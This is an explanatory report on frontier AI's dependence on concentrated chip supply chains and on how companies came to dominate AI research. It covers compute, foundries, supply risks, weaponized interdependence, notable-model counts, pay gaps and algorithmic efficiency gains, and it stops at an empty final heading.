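# Commercial dominance of frontier AI research and the security risks of shared chip supply chains

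## What is frontier AI made of, and what is a supply chain risk?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Private companies build nearly all of them and need very large numbers of specialised chips to train and run them. The firms that design, manufacture and assemble these chips and supply their memory are in several countries, and some steps have only one to three suppliers worldwide. A fault at one of those suppliers, or an order from the government with power over it, can therefore affect every leading AI developer at once. Governments and armed forces now use the same models and chips, and the United States and China each worry about how much of the supply chain the other controls.

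### Models, methods and compute

A model is a large file of numbers together with a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output. Developers find these numbers through training, in which they run huge amounts of text and other data through the model and gradually adjust the numbers to improve its predictions. Once training ends, anyone who has the file can copy it like any other file.

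An algorithmic advance is a new method that gives better results from the same computing power, or the same results from less. It might be a better way to arrange the calculations or choose the data. These methods spread through published papers and through people who change jobs.

Compute, the computing power that trains or runs a model, needs buildings, electricity and chips. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ of these operations, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). One chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 317 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips running constantly would take about twelve days.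 The training compute of frontier models has doubled roughly every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million over 13 years.

Better methods and more compute can substitute for each other up to a point. For a given result, a method that halves the compute required has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. A company that finds such a method tends to keep using all its chips to train a better model, so demand for hardware has kept growing.

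Governments that want some control over AI turn to compute first, partly because they can block shipments of chips, which they cannot do with ideas. Ansari points out that large training runs draw a lot of power in one place, so outsiders can detect them; that a seller or licensing office can refuse to supply chips; and that regulators can count computing operations. However, better methods get more capability out of the same number of operations, and Ansari lists them among the main threats to rules based on compute.

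### An AI chip and the firms behind it

An AI chip is a package of several pieces. The processor, or logic die, is a thin piece of silicon that does the arithmetic with tens of billions of tiny switches called transistors (Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion). Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it and feed it data fast enough to keep it working. Both are mounted on a densely wired base. Joining the pieces this way is called advanced packaging, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC sells a version called CoWoS.

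A shortage of processors, memory or packaging holds up the finished chip. *AI chip components documentation*, from the research group Epoch AI, treats the three as separate supplies because two chips can use very different amounts of each, so a count of finished chips does not show which component is scarce. The finished chip also needs many other chips around it. *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026) reports that a single AI server rack contains more than 4,500 packaged semiconductors, which account for over 95% of the rack's value.

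To make a processor, a factory starts with a polished disc of silicon called a wafer. It covers the wafer with a light-sensitive coating, shines light through a patterned mask, etches the pattern into the surface, and repeats the process for each layer. Isaacs (2025) told the US Senate's finance committee, on behalf of the American chipmakers' trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, that turning silicon into a packaged chip takes between 1,000 and 1,500 steps and that a product may cross borders 70 times or more on the way. The association has an interest in stressing how interconnected the industry is, and 70 is presumably near the top of the range.

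Chipmakers once did most of the work of designing and manufacturing chips themselves. Today Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI processors and send the designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, chiefly TSMC. Design and manufacturing split largely because factories are so expensive. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND Corporation paper, put the cost of a first-rate memory chip plant at about $200 million, and a foundry can spread such a cost over many customers. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, gave the idea early support in 1981 through MOSIS, a service that placed several customers' designs on one wafer so that they could share the cost. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) describes two of the larger separations. AMD decided in 2008 to split off its factories, which became GlobalFoundries a year later with an arm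 of the United Arab Emirates' government as main investor, and IBM sold its own factories to GlobalFoundries in 2015.

### From first customer to one percent

The US government bought the first integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby built an early version at Texas Instruments in 1958, without federal money but apparently with military buyers in mind. Private customers were sceptical. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major chip firm, left integrated circuits out of its new 360 series of computers. But in 1962 NASA chose the circuits for the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force soon did the same for its Minuteman II missile. By Slomovic's figures, federal agencies bought all of the circuits produced in 1962, worth $4 million. Their share fell to 72% in 1965 and 37% in 1968.

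By then, federal purchases had grown nearly thirtyfold, to $115 million, and the civilian market had grown even faster, partly because of military orders. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) cites an earlier estimate that each doubling of cumulative output cut production costs by 20 to 30%. Military buyers would pay very high prices for small, reliable parts, and the output they paid for brought prices down until civilian firms could afford them. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, written while he ran Fairchild's semiconductor division, Robert Noyce estimated that an initial $2 million of government money had grown into about $100 million of research spending. He thought much more of the new technology came from the companies' own research than from direct subsidy.

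By 1978 the government's share of the integrated circuit market had fallen to 10%. In the American market for all semiconductors, military and aerospace customers accounted for 50% of sales in 1960 and 10% in 1979, according to Slomovic. Those two figures exclude chips that companies such as IBM made for their own use, so the true shares were somewhat lower.

The military's influence over the technology shrank too. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) dates this to the 1970s, when military demand began to matter less to leading-edge work. In 1979 the Pentagon began a programme for very fast circuits to try to return to the leading edge, and by 1988 the programme's cost was approaching $1 billion. Intel refused to take part because it feared that security rules would limit what it could sell. Slomovic found that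 by 1988 only one system, the F-111D jet, was receiving the new chips.

Governments, including their armed forces, accounted for 1.0% of the $630.5 billion world chip market in 2024, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025). *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796B*, a release from the industry's statistics body, WSTS, reports that government demand grew 15% in 2025, while the whole market grew 26% and the computer segment more than 60%. At those rates, the government share fell to about 0.9%, or roughly $7 billion. AI processors alone brought in over $200 billion that year, according to the research firm Gartner (2026).

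The 1960s shares compare US federal purchases with American output, while the recent ones compare all governments' purchases with world sales, so they do not measure quite the same thing. The chips behind cloud computing that a ministry rents are probably counted under computers as well. The 1% therefore understates how much governments use chips, though a ministry that rents has even less say over what chipmakers build. The National Defense University's *Warfighter Advantage* (2025) describes the Pentagon's demand as having "limited influence over industry-wide trends".

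The Pentagon relied on IBM as its sole secure foundry from 2004, then moved the contract to GlobalFoundries after IBM sold the company its chip business. In 2018, GlobalFoundries decided to stop pursuing chip generations below 12 nanometres, where smaller numbers mean newer generations. That business decision ended the Pentagon's guaranteed access to state-of-the-art chips, as Blessing recounts. The ten-year contract the Pentagon signed with GlobalFoundries in 2023 still covers only 12 nanometres and larger, but AI processors now come from the 3 to 5 nanometre generations.

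### Interruption, tampering and leverage

People use "supply chain risk" for several different misfortunes, and a cure for one may do nothing about another.

Interruption means that parts stop arriving. The cause may be an earthquake, a war, a bankruptcy or a change of plan like the one at GlobalFoundries, and nobody need wish the buyer any harm. In the late 1980s American computer makers could not get enough memory chips after a 1986 trade agreement had restricted Japanese production and sales. IBM, which made its own, escaped the shortage. (American chipmakers disputed the cause. They said that the agreement had come too late, after cheap Japanese chips had already driven them out of the memory business.)

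Tampering means that parts arrive on time and look normal but have been altered. For instance, someone at the design firm or factory may have added a hidden malicious circuit, called a hardware Trojan. A related but more ordinary problem is counterfeiting, in which someone passes off an old or inferior part under a false label, usually for money. The Pentagon and the National Security Agency set up the Trusted Foundry Program in 2004 to secure reliable suppliers, and separate rules against counterfeits followed from 2013.

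Leverage means a government threatens to withhold parts to get something it wants. If the threat works, the parts keep arriving and the trade figures show no disruption.

A stockpile of spare chips helps when supply is interrupted. It does not protect against tampering if the spares came from the same factory, and it protects against leverage only briefly, because each generation of chips is soon outdated. Second suppliers have similar limits. The US government insisted on them in the 1960s, and they helped keep deliveries coming, but a second supplier that must obey the same foreign government offers no protection from that government.

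### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019), argues that the power to withhold comes from the shape of economic networks. It draws on research showing that large networks often grow unevenly, so that a few nodes, the hubs, end up with far more connections than the rest, and the imbalance lasts. This can happen without anyone intending it, because businesses gather at a hub for efficiency. A state may later discover that it has legal authority over the place through which everyone's money, goods or messages pass. Liberal theorists such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had held instead that global networks have many possible centres, that dependence mostly runs both ways, and that lopsided positions tend to even out as others fill the gaps.

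That state can watch what goes through the hub and learn what its adversaries are doing. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after the prison design in which one guard can observe every cell. The state can also cut an adversary off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

Besides authority over the hub, the state needs domestic laws and institutions that let it give the hub orders. The article's two cases differ in this respect. In financial messaging, the system through which banks arrange transfers, the United States and its allies can demand information and shut others out if they agree among themselves. On the internet, the United States can oblige companies to hand over information even without its allies' consent, but it has no institutions for making companies exclude another country. American market size and military strength are the same in both cases,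 so they cannot explain the difference. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) gives a looser definition. Under it, any "actor", potentially including a company, can exploit its position in a network for bargaining advantage.

Neither case concerns chips, and Farrell and Newman mention supply chains only in passing, as an area where anecdotes suggest something similar. Their argument still fits the structure of the chip industry fairly well. A production step with one to three suppliers is a hub, and a foundry can see from its orders who is building what. But a chip embargo works more slowly than cutting a bank off from messaging, which affects the bank the same day. Chips already in data centres keep working, so an embargo affects the next generation of machines, and its target can look for substitutes in the meantime. Chip sellers also depend partly on income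 from China, which bought about 24% of the world's chips in 2024, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. Whether the liberals or their critics are right about chips probably depends on how long it takes to build a manufacturer that can match TSMC.

### Degrees of decoupling

Decoupling is the deliberate reduction of two countries' dependence on each other's technology and suppliers, and it can be partial or complete. A government can begin by keeping a rival's parts out of its own weapons. A US defence law for fiscal year 2021 required the Pentagon to plan for removing adversaries' components by 2027. A government can also subsidise factories at home, as the United States did in 2022 with about $39 billion for manufacturing in the CHIPS and Science Act. It can block sales of its best chips to the rival, as the United States has done with China since October 2022. Complete decoupling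 would require two separate supply chains, each with its own design software, machines, materials, memory and foundries, and with nothing passing between them. Because one chip may cross many borders, much of the existing supply chain would have to be duplicated.

Decoupling from a rival also doesn't make a country self-sufficient. The United States could stop buying anything from China and still need Taiwan for processors, South Korea for memory and the Netherlands for the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. A country can decouple in only one direction, by ending sales to a rival but still buying from it.

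## How much of frontier AI research now comes from companies?

Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025. Universities built one alone and five with companies, and other organisations built two. A model counts as notable if Epoch AI has selected it for its database, for instance because it set a record, was historically important or drew many citations. These figures come from *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, the yearly statistical survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

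That puts industry's share of finished models at 91.6%, but a company can train a model with methods that a university invented. There is less evidence on who invents the methods, and it is more mixed.

### Who built the notable models

OpenAI released 19 of the 95 models from 2025, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, for a combined 42. Anthropic follows with seven and xAI with five. Tsinghua University has four in the same ranking and the University of Illinois three, but only one model counts as purely academic, so universities presumably built most of their models that year with companies. From 2014 to 2025, Google leads with 191 models, ahead of Meta with 86 and OpenAI with 59. Stanford and Tsinghua, the most prolific universities, have 26 each.

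The Index's breakdown by sector goes back to 2003, and industry's share has grown steadily over the past decade. The early part of the trend rests on little data. Epoch AI's entire database has only 215 models from before 2010, which its staff found mainly in textbooks and reviews, compared with more than 3,300 since. The yearly number of notable models rose from 33 in 2014 to 119 in 2023, then fell to 98 in 2024.

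The Index's publications give different country totals. Epoch keeps adding models to its database, including old ones, so the count depends on when the database was copied. The first edition of the chapter uses a copy from 12 February 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a revised edition of the full survey, uses one from 22 April. The web version of *Research and Development* gives the same country totals as the revised edition.

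| Notable models of 2025 | Copy of 12 February 2026 | Copy of 22 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95 | 102 |
| Industry | 87 (91.6%) | 93 (91.2%) |
| Academia | 1 | 2 |
| Industry and academia together | 5 | 5 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |
| United States | 50 | 59 |
| China | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 |
| Released without training code | 80 | 81 |

Figures without a date come from the February copy. The sector shares barely differ between the two copies. A model counts for every country where one of its authors' institutions is based. The United States gained nine models while the list grew by only seven, probably because Epoch also filled in missing countries for models it already had. The revised edition still includes a remark that fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024, but the counts are now 102 for 2025 and 98 for 2024.

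### How Epoch AI picks them

To enter the database at all, a model must have reliable documentation, must learn from data, and must be something that somebody actually trained. Epoch's staff then mark it as notable if it meets any one of these tests:

- more than 5,000 citations (a shorter description by Epoch AI gives 1,000);
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
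- more than a million monthly users;
- the best performance of its time on a task of real interest, usually on a recognised benchmark;
- comparable historical significance;
- the staff's own judgement that it is as notable as the others.

The cost and user tests are defined in ways that favour companies. A model can qualify on training cost even if it breaks no record, and the threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive model. If that model cost $400 million, the threshold would be $4 million, which few university groups can spend. Research prototypes, unlike products, hardly ever reach the million monthly users that the user test requires. The citation test should help universities, but 5,000 citations usually take years to collect, so it makes little difference for models from 2025.

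Epoch's search for models is biased in the same direction. Its staff monitor news, benchmarks and releases from key labs. They aim to add the most prominent models within days, while others can take months. Coverage is best for language and vision models and probably worse in specialised fields such as audio generation.

Still, the bias would have to be very large to bring industry's share down to 80%. Epoch would have to have missed about 14 models from outside industry, and it found only eight. In the ten weeks between the two copies, the academic count rose by one and the industrial count by six. So 91.6% seems a fair estimate of industry's share of the expensive and widely used models.

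### Papers and citations

Universities still write most AI papers. Among publications from 2024 with a known affiliation, Stanford HAI attributes 68.1% to academia, 12.4% to government institutions, 11.5% to industry and 4.6% to nonprofits. The chart of notable models has no separate category for government institutions, although they publish slightly more than companies. Industry's share is about a quarter in the United States and 18% in China. These are shares of about 258,000 English-language publications, most of which have little to do with frontier models.

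The Index also lists each year's 100 most-cited AI publications, which is closer to a measure of influence. Academia also leads this list every year. Industry had 17 of the 100 in 2021, 19 in 2022 and six in 2024. These counts exclude papers that companies wrote with universities, which is why Google alone can appear on seven papers from 2024. The drop may mean that companies now keep their best work to themselves, or that they publish more of it with academic partners. It may also partly reflect the rise of Chinese research, as China's count in the top 100 rose from 33 to 41 over the same years. Citations take time to build up, so the 2024 list could still change.

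*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that 12% of industry-funded papers reach a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. These figures classify papers by funding rather than authorship, so a professor's paper counts as industry-funded if a company grant supported it. Companies may well give their grants to groups that were already successful.

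Papers are also cited more for being useful than for being original. In *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia*, Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026) tried to measure originality directly. They extracted the methods, tools, datasets and metrics mentioned in 17,783 papers from three language-processing conferences and 25,305 US patents, all from 2000 to 2022. They then calculated how far apart in meaning these items were, assuming that more distant items are harder to combine. Academic work scored as more novel, most clearly in patents, while companies had an advantage in datasets. However, an unusual combination can be useless, and the data stop in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

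### Where the methods came from

The next table takes twelve influential methods and gives the main institutions behind the first paper on each.

| Method | What it does | Year | Introduced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Splits a network into parts, of which only some do much of the work on a given input | 1991 | MIT and University of Toronto |
| Attention | Lets a model weigh which parts of the input matter for the next output | 2014 | Université de Montréal, with Jacobs University Bremen |
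| Diffusion | Generates images or other data by removing noise step by step | 2015 | Stanford and UC Berkeley |
| Byte-pair encoding for language models | Breaks rare words into common fragments | 2015 | University of Edinburgh |
| Transformer | Builds a whole network around attention, so that it can process a passage in parallel | 2017 | Google, with the University of Toronto |
| Learning from human feedback, with deep networks | Trains a model towards the outputs that people prefer | 2017 | OpenAI (then a nonprofit) and Google's DeepMind |
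| AdamW | Improves the rule for adjusting a model's numbers in training | 2017 | University of Freiburg |
| ZeRO | Divides a model's memory needs among many chips | 2019 | Microsoft |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | Work out how to divide compute between a larger model and more data | 2022 | Google's DeepMind |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less traffic to and from memory | 2022 | Stanford, with the University at Buffalo |
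| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Learns from people's preferences without a separate scoring model | 2023 | Stanford, with the research institute CZ Biohub |
| GRPO | Compares several answers to one question and reinforces the better ones | 2024 | DeepSeek, with Tsinghua and Peking universities |

Universities introduced several of the basic ideas, including attention, mixture of experts and diffusion, and later contributed FlashAttention and DPO. The transformer, which nearly all of today's language models are based on, came from companies, as did the first methods for training at very large scale.

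Who first introduced a method is also partly a matter of judgment, since it depends on where one starts. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin were training software agents on human feedback in 2008, well before OpenAI and DeepMind did it with deep networks. Mixture of experts had been in the academic literature for a quarter of a century before a Google team made it work in very large language models in 2017.

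Picking a dozen methods by hand can bias the result. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) instead includes only methods used in at least one of two prominent open models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, regardless of how often a method has been cited. It catalogues 36 methods from the models' technical reports, all used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large general collection of data.

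That catalogue attributes 29 of the 36 methods to industry and seven to academia. Industry's lead is widest in methods for spreading training over many chips, where companies introduced eight of the nine. Each sector introduced two methods for preparing data and breaking up text.

This is the best evidence that companies originate most algorithmic advances, but it has obvious weaknesses. Companies built both models, and developers tend to cite their own colleagues. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 methods listed for its model. Excluding those five, companies still account for 24 of the remaining 31 methods across both models, so DeepSeek's own methods don't explain the lead.

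A more serious problem is that the catalogue lists the version of a technique now in use and omits the earlier work behind it. Mixture of experts appears only as DeepSeek's 2024 variant, under industry. Attention is included in the entry for Google's transformer and has no separate entry. The labels also obscure some joint work between companies and universities. LLM.int8(), a way of running large models with less precise numbers, is labelled as industry, though its lead author was a doctoral student at the University of Washington.

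Barnett also left out post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour with methods such as human feedback, DPO and GRPO. Developers have put much more compute into that stage since 2024, so a count of pre-training methods covers less of the field than it used to.

The catalogue suggests that universities can still invent important methods. Barnett estimates that about half of the methods could have been developed on eight or fewer Nvidia H100 chips. But among the methods whose experiments needed significant computing, the number of operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

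### The methods nobody can see

Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 made a good test because their developers described their training in detail. Few developers now do this. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 were released without their training code, the program that turns data into a finished model, and only four came with training code under an open-source licence. In 2020, about as many models had open training code as were released without any. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the model size, training data size and training time for several of their most compute-intensive models.

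Some of the 95 are "open-weight" models, whose file of numbers anyone can download. The file reveals how the developers arranged the network but not how they trained it. Another 45 are available mainly through an API, a connection that lets customers send requests to a model on the company's own computers. Outsiders can test such a model extensively and still learn very little about the methods behind it.

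This secrecy could bias the record in either direction. If a company invents a method and keeps it secret, its contribution is undercounted, and a university group that later rediscovers and publishes the method gets the credit. But a company can also build on published academic work without disclosing it, which makes universities' influence on the frontier look too small. The steep fall in highly cited industry papers after 2022 is consistent with more secrecy, but it doesn't show how much went unpublished.

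### Joint work

Asking whether companies or universities made an advance assumes that they work separately. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) tests how far this is true, using about 127,000 AI preprints (papers posted online before formal review) from 2021 to 2025. A language model sorted the papers by their authors' employers, and its labels matched a human check on 93 of 100 papers.

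More than a third of the papers from 2025 had no clear affiliation. Maganur and Kejriwal inspected a sample of 50 such papers for each year and divided up the rest in the same proportions. On these adjusted figures, universities alone wrote 64% of the 2025 preprints, companies alone 9%, and the two together 28%. The shares in 2021 were almost identical, at 64%, 9% and 27%, even though the yearly number of papers had more than tripled. (The sorting treats government and military email addresses as academic, so the study can't show what governments contribute.)

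To judge whether 28% is high, they divided the actual share of joint papers by the share expected if authors teamed up at random, since larger teams are more likely to include people from both sectors by chance. The resulting index would be 1 if authors' employers made no difference to whom they wrote with. For example, if 70% of authors work at universities and 30% at companies, a random team of five would include both kinds with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵ − 0.3⁵, or about 83%. If only 20% of real papers are joint, the index is 0.20 / 0.83, or about 0.24.

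The monthly index was mostly between 0.23 and 0.37, or between 0.33 and 0.47 after adjusting for unclear affiliations. It stayed flat in machine learning and language processing but rose slightly, from a lower level, in human-computer interaction.

Maganur and Kejriwal interpret this as a "deepening institutional divide", but their data don't really show the divide deepening. Random mixing is a strange baseline, because people mostly write papers with colleagues at their own institution, and two universities in the same city would probably also score well below 1. The change over time is more informative, and companies and universities worked together about as often, relative to chance, in 2025 as before ChatGPT. However, the index counts all preprints equally, so a company could have closed off its frontier work completely without changing the index much.

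The data show at most that companies build about nine in ten notable models and introduced most of the published pre-training methods in two leading open models of 2024. It is still unclear whether companies originate most algorithmic advances. Nobody has made a comparable count for post-training, and only the companies themselves could make one for closed frontier models.

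## Why did companies overtake universities and governments?

Academic laboratories built about 65% of large AI models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024). The paper covers 650 notable models and counts a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. In 2022, companies working alone built about 81% of the large models.

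The usual explanation is that companies have more computing power, skilled people and data. The evidence is good for computing power and skilled people but thin for data. Newer research also suggests that the most valuable methods save more compute as training runs get larger, so a company with a big cluster can gain more from a published idea than the university that came up with it.

### Compute

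University researchers started the race for computing power. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, by a wide margin. They trained their model, AlexNet, on graphics processors (GPUs), which people had mostly bought for video games. Until then, most AI researchers had used the same ordinary processors and competed mainly on ideas.

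In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) treated the contest as a natural experiment because hardly anyone had expected the result. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences. They used the conferences outside AI, which GPUs had barely affected, to estimate how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences if nothing had changed.

| Group | Papers a year at each AI conference, compared with that estimate |
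|---|---|
| Large technology firms | 44 more |
| Universities ranked 1 to 50 in the world | 40 more |
| Universities ranked 201 to 300 | 14 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301 to 500 | 5 fewer |

The top universities gained almost as much as the companies, partly by writing papers with them, while lower-ranked universities lost ground. Ahmed and Wahed blame unequal access to compute. The wording of the papers provides some support for this explanation, because large firms published more on deep learning, the branch of AI that needs the most computing. But top universities also have more money and can hire stronger staff, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hardware.

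Besiroglu and colleagues examined the hardware used in 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did, and roughly 30% of the teams with industry authors had better equipment than the best academic teams. Government supercomputers did not close the gap. ProtT5-XXL, the largest protein-sequence model from an academically led team, ran on machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and still used less than 1% of the compute used for the largest industrial model.

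Frontier AI research takes engineers as well as chips, because someone has to divide the work among thousands of processors and deal with the ones that fail. Companies employ engineers for this, while doctoral students in machine learning mostly work alone or in small teams. Several leading AI companies also own cloud businesses, or have a partner that does, so their researchers get computing time cheaply.

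Larger budgets explain much of the companies' lead. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* repeats the main figures from a 2023 article in *Science* by Ahmed, Wahed and Neil Thompson. In 2021, US federal agencies spent or planned to spend $1.5 billion on AI, and the European Union $1.2 billion. Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone in 2019. Eastwood, in *Study*, an article from MIT's business school, adds that the American figure leaves out the Department of Defense, so it understates total US government spending on AI.

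Either government could therefore have paid for one laboratory of DeepMind's size, but governments tend to divide research money among many institutions. In May 2023 the US government announced $140 million for seven national AI research institutes, or $20 million each. Training AlphaGo Zero, a single DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, had cost an estimated $35 million several years earlier.

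### Pay and departures

Hinton stopped working full time at Toronto in 2013, when he sold a start-up to Google and joined the company with Krizhevsky and Sutskever. Many others made similar moves. According to the *Science* article, companies hired 21% of new AI PhDs in 2004 and nearly 70% in 2020, compared with 30 to 40% in the life sciences over the same period. Their hiring of AI faculty from American computer science departments grew eightfold from 2006.

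These older studies lacked data on earnings and often lost track of researchers who stopped publishing. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) solved both problems by matching published researchers to confidential employment records at the US Census Bureau. It followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. Industry employed 48% of them in 2001 and 68% in 2019.

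| Yearly earnings near the top 1% of AI researchers, in 2015 dollars | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Academia | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Difference | $294,000 | about $1.55 million |

The pay gap between AI researchers in industry and academia grew about fivefold, compared with only 75% among scientists in all fields. The industry figures are probably too low, because they count stock options only once employees cash them in. Average pay for academic AI researchers fell by 22% after inflation, though much of this probably reflects a growing number of doctoral students and part-time teachers in the data.

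Departures from academia rose along with pay. Around 2010, about 2.2% of academic AI researchers left for industry each year, and by the early 2020s about 3.4% did. Among those under 40, the rate rose from 4.4% to 6.6%. About 70% of those who left stayed in industry over the next five years. The yearly losses are small but cumulative, and they deprive universities of people who would have trained the next generation of researchers.

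Akcigit and colleagues also compared people who left for companies with people who moved between universities, since people who change jobs may differ from those who stay. Three years after the move, the company group's output of papers had fallen by 64% relative to the university group's, while its patents had risen more than sixfold from a low base. The company group earned 63% more. For scientists in general, the pay premium for leaving for a company was 23%.

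The effect of pay on this movement is hard to separate from the effect of compute, because the same employers offered both high salaries and large clusters. After 2017, the year Google published the transformer, young researchers moved increasingly to firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees, while moves to other firms stayed flat. That fits the idea that people followed compute. However, Google turned 20 in 2018, so part of the change may only be Google reaching the 20-year threshold. The pay records cover only the United States and end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

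### Data

Language models have learned mostly from public web pages, books and code, and universities can download much of that too. Brookings cites the 100 billion or so messages that WhatsApp users sent each day in 2020 as an example of data that universities cannot match, but it is a poor example because WhatsApp encrypts messages and its owner, Meta, cannot read them.

A company could still have better text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites a large comparison of web datasets. Most of the older datasets were within a factor of three of one another in the compute a model needed to reach the same result. The makers of one newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain. The choice of text therefore matters, but even a tenfold gain is small next to the differences in compute.

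This may be changing. The revised version of the same paper cites an argument from September 2026 that most of the recent progress in pre-training comes from data. If that is right, the advantage probably comes less from owning data than from filtering and generating it, which again takes compute and staff. Companies also have records of how people use their chatbots, which are presumably more useful for post-training, though nobody seems to have measured their value.

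### Methods that save more at larger scale

Gundlach and colleagues, a team based mainly at MIT, found that the most important published methods may have widened the gap between large and small laboratories, even though open research should narrow it by letting anyone use them.

They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the savings came from, they took a small modern transformer, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much extra compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. They tested five kinds of parts:

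- activation functions, which determine how each unit in the network responds to its input;
- positional encodings, which represent the order of the words;
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range;
- learning-rate schedules, which set how large the adjustments are at each stage of training;
- optimisers, which work out the adjustments.

Most of these changes saved less than a factor of two. The team also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, which reads text one piece after another. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of breaking up text brought the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

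The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on the same public web text. They measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better, and subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model could avoid. The remaining loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the modern transformer, where C is compute. A transformer with four parts reverted to older versions had an exponent of −0.089, almost the same as the modern one. The later improvements therefore help by about the same factor at every size, while the switch from LSTMs to transformers helps more as compute grows.

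A simplified example shows why the exponent matters so much. Suppose loss falls as C^(−a) with an old method and as C^(−b) with a new one, where b is greater than a. C is the budget, measured in units of a small reference run on which both methods do equally well. To match the new method's loss at budget C, a laboratory using the old method would need a budget X such that X^(−a) = C^(−b), which gives X = C^(b/a). The new method therefore saves a factor of C^(b/a) ÷ C, or C^(b/a − 1).

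| Budget C with the new method | Budget the old method would need, if b/a = 1.1 | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 10⁶ | 10^6.6 | about 4 times |
| 10¹² | 10^13.2 | about 16 times |

The numbers in this table are illustrative. The measured exponents for LSTMs and transformers have a ratio of nearly 1.4, so each thousandfold increase in the budget would multiply the saving by about 15.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to the compute of a typical notable model of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations.

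| Change | Estimated saving at that scale | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | Yes |
| From an older rule for dividing compute between model size and data to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times | Yes |
| Everything else they counted, including mixture of experts | 2.6 times | Apparently not |
| All together | about 3,360 times | |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes make up 88% of the total. That leaves a factor of about 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000. Data or many small improvements may account for this gap, or the older estimate may be too high. Another researcher has argued that the estimate is about ten times too high, which would eliminate the gap.

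The 3,360 figure is very rough. The experiments used around 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond them. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the small-scale results held fixed. People have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than large LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve. The finding that these two changes account for most of the progress is more robust than any of the multipliers.

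Published methods are less useful to a laboratory without a large cluster. At 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of algorithmic advances may have reduced the computation needed by a factor of only about 20, which is less than chips improved over a similar period. Such a laboratory may also overlook good methods because they look ordinary in small experiments.

That second problem is less serious than it sounds. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's steeper curve in final experiments that took three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017. Many universities could test a new method the same way, by training it at several small sizes and comparing the slopes. But small runs can also mislead people who have plenty of compute. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended too little data for large models, partly because they had worked out their rule on small ones.

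### How much is secret sauce?

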